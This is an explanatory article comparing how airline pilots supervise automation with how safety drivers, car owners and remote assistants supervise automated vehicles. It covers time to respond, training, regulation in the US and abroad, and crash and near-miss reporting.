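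Transferring control of a drone can be more dangerous than boredom. In April 2006, a US border patrol drone, a Predator B, crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had frozen, so he moved control to the one beside it, which a colleague normally used to operate the camera. The lever that had adjusted the camera now controlled the engine, and it was in the position that cuts off the fuel. The NTSB found that the pilot had not followed the checklist, which called for matching the levers on the two consoles before switching. A remote driver who takes over a car faces a similar risk if the positions of the wheel or pedals in the control room do not match the car's at that moment.

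Air traffic controllers are the best overall model for remote assistants, mainly because both jobs depend on keeping the workload within what people can handle. An important difference is that controllers look for conflicts before anyone asks, while remote assistants wait for the car to detect a problem and so cannot help with a hazard it has missed. Controllers also give instructions that pilots must normally obey.

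### Too busy and not busy enough

Employing enough assistants to handle emergencies makes their work duller on ordinary days. In the invented example above, with 43 cars per person, each assistant receives a request about every 84 seconds. If the software improves so that each car needs help only once every ten hours, and staffing stays the same, a request arrives about every 14 minutes, which is within the range that Cummings and colleagues tested.

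A company could respond by cutting staff, and Waymo told Markey that its staffing would change as requests became rarer. Cutting staff keeps the remaining assistants busy, but it also removes the spare people who would answer calls in a power cut. Giving reserves other useful work that they can drop at once, such as reviewing recorded sessions, could keep them alert. Controllers and pilots also struggle to stay alert when they have little to do, though an airline pilot cannot switch to other work.

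### What the rules say

No US federal standard governs remote assistance, according to Markey's report. In March 2026 he asked the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced a bill on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need, how much delay the data link may have and what companies must report.

California regulates remote supervision more extensively than any other state. Its April 2026 rules set licence, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the California DMV. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can limit fleet size for safety reasons.

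The Robot Report says that emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. In December 2025, a San Francisco dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the first such message. The new rule should speed up the company's response, though a car stuck waiting for an answer may not be able to leave.

Texas is also tightening its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight among the changes.

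Other countries have made different choices:

- **Germany** requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, who can approve a manoeuvre or switch off automated driving from a distance. Under a 2022 ordinance, this person needs an engineering or technician's qualification as well as a driving licence. Separate rules have allowed remote driving since December 2025, for a five-year trial.
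- **The United Kingdom** passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, which will make companies obtain a licence to run vehicles with no responsible person on board. The government expected the full system to start in late 2027. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised banning remote driving from abroad.
- **China** issued national guidance in December 2023 that lets fully automated taxis use remote safety staff, with the city's approval, if there is at least one person for every three vehicles.

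China's ratio would require 1,000 people for Waymo's 3,000 vehicles if all of them were on the road. That many staff would be much safer in a power cut, when each person would have three calls to answer instead of 43, but on an ordinary day most of them could have almost nothing to do. A fixed ratio also doesn't vary with how often the vehicles request help or whether the staff also drive them. A limit on how long a vehicle may wait for an answer, tested under a simulated surge in requests, would address the problem in San Francisco more directly.

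The US rule for small drones, the FAA's Part 107, is even stricter. It allows one person to fly only one drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. It would allow one person to oversee several highly automated drones and would place more of the responsibility on the company that operates them.

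## Where does the comparison between pilots and automated-driving operators break down?

The comparison is more useful for predicting how people will fail than for preventing those failures. Trained pilots lose track of what their automation is doing, so untrained drivers very probably will too. But the airlines' remedies rely on time to think, a trained colleague and an employer who can insist on practice, and most drivers have none of these. It is also unclear how much the remedies improved safety, because airlines adopted them while aircraft, warning systems and safety reporting were improving.

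Papadimitriou and colleagues searched 74 studies for lessons that could transfer between road, air, sea and rail. They rated findings as transferable, potentially transferable or not transferable. The "not transferable" rating covers both findings that don't suit another kind of transport and findings that few researchers have studied, so it doesn't always mean that a finding would fail elsewhere. The researchers call the ratings preliminary.

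### Time to respond

The crew of Air France flight 447 had more than four minutes to recover, while an attentive safety driver at Tempe would have had less than two seconds to start braking. Airline practices that involve talking work less well in such a short time. If the two warnings in a two-challenge rule took three seconds each, including the wait for a reply, a car at 100 km/h would travel about 170 metres before anyone took control.

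Pilots also sometimes have only seconds to respond. Every take-off has a speed above which the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway, and if an engine fails just below it, the captain has to decide immediately whether to stop. At 140 knots, each second of hesitation uses 72 metres of runway. In flight, a collision-avoidance alert can require a sudden climb or descent, and the pilot should respond within about five seconds.

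Pilots can react this fast because they have done most of the thinking beforehand. They calculate the speed and agree on the reasons for stopping before the take-off begins, and the collision alert indicates which way to go. They also know that take-off is dangerous. A driver's emergency can come at any time, and the driver usually has to work out whether to brake or swerve.

Deciding in advance how to respond to a problem transfers well to cars, unlike diagnosing a fault together. Google's early test drivers had instructions to take control whenever they felt it necessary, so they didn't first have to establish that the car was wrong.

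Level 3 owners have longer to take over, but researchers disagree about how long people need to regain awareness of the traffic. In some of the experiments that Papadimitriou and colleagues reviewed, drivers' awareness stopped improving after four to eight seconds, but in another it was still improving after more than 20. People may recognise an imminent collision well before they can judge the positions and speeds of the cars around them.

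### Traffic and outside help

Roads are more crowded and much less predictable than most airspace, which weakens the case for learning in simulators. In *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?* (2017), former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart points out that street scenes vary far more than the situations pilots practise, and that drivers' skills vary far more than pilots'.

Airline simulators are realistic enough for pilots to qualify on an aircraft without flying it first. In his follow-up article, *Self Driving Safety Steps Into The Unknown*, Hart says nobody can simulate streets that well, so companies have to test automated cars in real traffic. A responsible company does this only once the car is very reliable, but people become poor at monitoring a car that reliable. He concludes that a crash like the one at Tempe was a matter of time and reflects a problem for the whole industry.

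Hart discloses that he consulted for Uber to help it resume testing after that crash. His argument explains why some test driver would eventually be checking a mirror at the wrong moment, but it is less convincing when applied to a driver who spent a third of the trip looking down.

Practice can still help drivers, even though roads are unpredictable. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe an experiment by Koustanaï and colleagues with 28 drivers and a collision warning system. None of those who had practised with the system in a simulator crashed, compared with 20% of those who had only read about it and 40% of those who knew nothing about it. The result is encouraging but fragile, because each group had only nine or ten people and those percentages represent about two and four drivers.

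Pilots also plan their route and its alternatives before departure, so they can compare the autopilot's behaviour with that plan. According to the Delft review, this is less useful for car drivers, who make many different trips and rarely plan them systematically. A safety driver on a fixed test loop could easily plan the route in advance.

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart and can clear space around one in trouble, but a driver has nobody comparable to call. The CRM lesson that a crew should use people outside the vehicle therefore applies less well to driving. Even in aviation, this help has limits. In 1972, a controller near Miami saw that an airliner was losing height but asked the crew a vague question, and the airliner crashed.

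A car also has an advantage over an aircraft because it can usually stop. Hart wanted automation to have "graceful exits", safe ways to cope when it fails or meets something its designers did not foresee. He doubted that engineers could soon build them for unknown problems in either industry, and cited the airliner that pilots landed on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines.

Robotaxis now routinely stop by themselves, which is a good response to many problems, but not when the stopped car blocks a fire crew. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) quotes NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison as saying that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

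### Colleagues, training and procedures

Papadimitriou and colleagues judge that research on teamwork does not apply to roads, because one person drives a car. This is true for owners, who have no trained colleague to cross-check them, but not for all test vehicles, since some carry two trained people. Remote assistants usually handle requests alone but often work near others who could help.

Airlines choose their pilots, test them repeatedly and retrain them when the automation changes significantly. Hart says car designers must assume that most drivers will get no training, which makes it hard to copy the airlines' approach of having pilots regularly rehearse rare emergencies.

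Safety drivers are much closer to pilots in this respect, because they are paid professionals whose employer can select them, watch their performance and take them off the road. Uber could in principle do all of this with the Tempe driver, but its supervisors hardly looked at the footage.

Drivers' lack of training also strengthens one part of the comparison. The Southampton researchers Banks, Plant and Stanton argue in *Driving aviation forward* that if highly trained pilots still misunderstand what mode their automation is in, untrained drivers will too.

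The FAA has formally defined the roles of the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. Banks and colleagues find no such definition for the driver of an automated car, whose role the SAE levels leave largely open to interpretation. The researchers suggest three roles, "driver driving", "driver monitor" and "driver not driving", and one person may take on all three during a single trip.

The spoken routines of the cockpit depend on agreed roles. "You have the flight controls" works because both pilots know what the reply should be and who controls the aircraft once they hear it. A company can write equivalent procedures for its safety drivers and remote assistants, but nobody can make a private owner follow them.

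Airline pilots work for a limited number of employers, who can reach them for training, but the United States alone has more than 200 million licensed drivers. Volunteers who borrowed Volvos in Boston each received about 90 minutes of individual instruction and still became distracted. Giving ten million owners the same amount of instruction would take 15 million hours, or a year's work for about 7,500 full-time instructors.

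The large number of drivers is less of an obstacle when the change is made to the car. A carmaker can send stricter driver monitoring to every compatible vehicle in one software update, whereas an airline cannot retrain all its pilots that quickly.

### The differences by role

| Difference from an airline pilot | Safety driver | Level 2 owner | Level 3 owner | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
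| Time to respond | Often a few seconds, without warning | Often a few seconds, without warning | Often about ten seconds after a request | Usually seconds to minutes |
| Traffic | Dense, though the route may be familiar | Dense and varied | Motorway-type roads under the UN rule | Many unfamiliar scenes, seen through cameras |
| Outside help | Support staff at some companies | None | None | Supervisors and field staff |
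| Second trained person | Sometimes | No | No | Often nearby, but not on the same task |
| Selection and retesting | By the employer | Ordinary driving licence | Ordinary driving licence | By the employer |
| Standard procedures | Company rules | Manual and on-screen instructions | Manual and takeover requests | Company rules |
| How to reach them | Through a few employers | Through carmakers, dealers and the car itself | Through carmakers, dealers and the car itself | Through a few employers |
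| Airline lesson that fits worst | Discussing a fault before acting | Crew cross-checks and regular retesting | Continuous monitoring | Practice in manual control |

Safety drivers resemble pilots most closely, mainly because they are employed to supervise the vehicle. Level 2 owners have much the same monitoring task but almost none of the support. The comparison is weakest for Level 3 owners, whom the system allows to stop monitoring, and for remote assistants, who do not control the vehicle.

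### Did human-factors training make airlines safe?

Much of the case for copying airlines assumes that training pilots about automation, teamwork and their own limits is what made flying safe. Casner and Hutchins defend this claim with the history of US airline crash rates:

1. The rate fell steeply in the 1960s, which they attribute to jet engines and radar, and then levelled off.
2. It did not drop immediately when the FAA required terrain warnings in 1974 or collision warnings in 1993.
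3. Advanced autopilots arrived in 1983 and had spread to about half the fleet by 1996, but the rate stayed the same.
4. It improved in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The cockpit changed little in those years, they say, and neither the rules nor the supply of new pilots changed abruptly. Airlines had, however, built research on people and automation into their training.

The last step is weaker than it looks, because both the rules and the equipment changed. CRM training became compulsory in 1998, which favours their explanation. But in the late 1990s airlines also began to install a better terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and can warn the crew much earlier. The FAA later made the system compulsory.

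The reasoning also gives a doubtful answer when applied to the original terrain warnings. Wiener and Curry reported that crashes into terrain fell sharply after the mandate, but the overall crash rate did not drop at once in 1974. Judged by the overall rate alone, the warnings might seem to have achieved little. A device can nearly eliminate one kind of crash without visibly changing the total, especially if other kinds become more common.

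Timing is a problem for the training explanation too. United began its CRM programme in 1981, more than 15 years before the improvement. Training may well take that long to spread and change habits, but equipment also takes years to spread as airlines replace old aircraft.

Hart instead presents the 80% fall in the US airline fatality rate since the mid-1990s as an example of what voluntary collaboration can achieve. His evidence is also mainly about timing, in that the fall coincided with airlines starting to work together on safety problems. He counts deaths while Casner and Hutchins count crashes, so they are explaining slightly different improvements. In his later article, Hart asks whether airlines would be so safe without uniform federal standards, which adds another possible explanation.

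Looking at each type of crash separately would be a better test, since the explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Crashes that should have fallen most | Why it is hard to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Better terrain warnings | Flying into the ground under control | Crews also learned to respond to the warnings |
| More reliable engines | Those that begin with an engine failure | Crews also practised engine failures |
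| Better simulators | Loss of control and mishandled emergencies | Airlines used them to teach CRM |
| Flight-data monitoring and shared reports | Those that follow a recurring problem, such as landing too fast | They spread at about the same time as the training |
| Human-factors training | Those caused by mode confusion, poor monitoring or poor teamwork | It overlaps with everything above |

Several modest improvements could also have combined to produce the fall. If three independent measures had each cut the risk by 40%, the remaining risk would have been 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22% of the original. That is a fall of 78%, close to the one Hart describes.

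Training probably contributed, but nobody knows how much. It changes how crews behave, at least for a while, and Papadimitriou and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who experienced automation failures during training became less complacent. A car industry that copied the training but not the equipment or the reporting might get only a small part of the benefit.

### How aviation learns from mistakes

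Some of that reporting depends on people admitting their own errors. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to report confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally does not punish an accidental violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. Some airlines also run their own reporting programmes.

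Incident reports can reveal that a problem exists but are poor at showing how common it is. Papadimitriou and colleagues repeat a claim that 77% of incidents in NASA's database are related to overreliance on automation. They also describe a study of 143 incidents from the same database in which overreliance accounted for less than 3% of errors in situation awareness. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows how often overreliance occurs on ordinary flights. The first probably comes from incidents that researchers had selected because automation was involved.

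Recorded flight data fill part of this gap because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. An airline can search thousands of uneventful flights for steep or fast approaches and compare its findings with those of other airlines. Hart says that in aviation "anybody's accident is everybody's accident", and that airlines do not advertise themselves as the safest.

Carmakers do compete on safety. Hart thinks this has helped, because new features spread faster when buyers look for safety ratings. But a company that shares what it has learned may lose an advantage, and cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust problems.

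Automated-vehicle companies seem more willing to share their methods than the numbers that would show how well those methods work. Waymo published its whole framework for managing fatigue but would not tell Senator Markey how often its cars request help.

### What exists for automated vehicles in 2026

The main national source of crash data in the United States is an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires companies to report crashes if automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the 30 seconds allow for handoffs and possible mode confusion, a term also used in aviation.

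The order names 106 companies. They have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For vehicles above Level 2, they must also report within five days any crash that requires a tow truck, and report many less serious crashes monthly. NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 cars and about 5,400 on more highly automated vehicles.

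| | US airlines | US automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Confidential reports to NASA and to airline programmes | NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not cover them |
| Protection for people who admit a mistake | Limited protection from FAA penalties | Largely up to the employer |
| Shared data | Airlines pool reports and flight data | NHTSA publishes crash reports, without total mileage |
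| Independent investigation | NTSB, for every airline accident | NTSB, for selected crashes and incidents |

Some commenters on the order wanted it to cover near misses. NHTSA refused because this would add to the companies' work. It estimates that the current order takes the average company about 175 hours a year, roughly a month of one person's time. That is not much for a carmaker, but there could be far more near misses than crashes, and companies would need a workable definition of a near miss.

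The omission matters because a supervisor's mistake often doesn't lead to a collision. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, but it hit nothing, so the incident did not meet the order's definition of a crash. An incident in which a robotaxi only delays an ambulance would not meet it either.

NHTSA also declined to collect total mileage, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Without mileage, the public cannot calculate crash rates from the reports. If one company had 40 crashes in ten million miles and another had 20 in two million, the first would show twice as many crashes in the published totals but have less than half the crash rate. NHTSA warns that totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because more than one company may have reported the same crash.

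The reports are public, except for personal details and information companies may claim as business secrets. Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, called mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's work. Public reports help hold companies to account, but a safety driver is unlikely to use one to admit nodding off. US law protects carmakers' employees who report safety defects, which is different from protecting people who report their own mistakes. Aviation has both public investigations and confidential reports, and each produces information that the other would miss.

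Independent checks are also necessary because a company can be wrong about having fixed a problem. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars might pass stopped school buses, and said it had already updated every affected vehicle in November. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the update was adequate. The remote assistant's mistake in Austin also came after the update, so the software may not be the whole explanation.

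Hart suggested that regulators set uniform minimum standards and let companies compete over how to meet them. NHTSA is now moving towards such standards. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule that would identify what automated vehicles must be able to do, with repeatable tests and measures to track safety. Morrison hopes to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal. Testing the vehicle alone will not show how well people supervise it.

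### What aviation could learn from driving

Banks and colleagues argue that aviation could learn from cars about shared control, in which the person and the automation both act on the vehicle. They describe Airbus as favouring "hard" automation, which can override the pilot, and Boeing as favouring "soft" automation, which the pilot can override. They find no evidence that either approach is better overall.

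Cars mix the two approaches. Emergency braking activates without the driver's approval, while the driver can override adaptive cruise control at any time. Some lane-keeping systems nudge the car back towards its lane, and the driver can steer against them. In a fuller version of shared control, the driver could ask for more or less help from moment to moment, and the system could suggest taking over a task or block an unsafe lane change.

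Shared control could keep pilots more involved than switching the autopilot fully on or off. There is some evidence for this on the road, where drivers used to steering alongside the automation are more willing to step in. But shared control also creates new ways to misunderstand who is doing what, as the pilot of Asiana flight 214 did with the autothrottle. Banks and colleagues accept that shared control works only if people understand what the system can do, and that it does not cure complacency. They cite a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 in which the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip.

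Road researchers routinely measure how long a takeover lasts and how well it goes, but Papadimitriou and colleagues at Delft found no equivalent standard measures in aviation, shipping or rail. This surprised them, given how long airliners have been automated. The pilot flying Air France 447 took the controls almost at once but then pulled the nose up, so aviation would need to measure the quality of a takeover as well as its speed.
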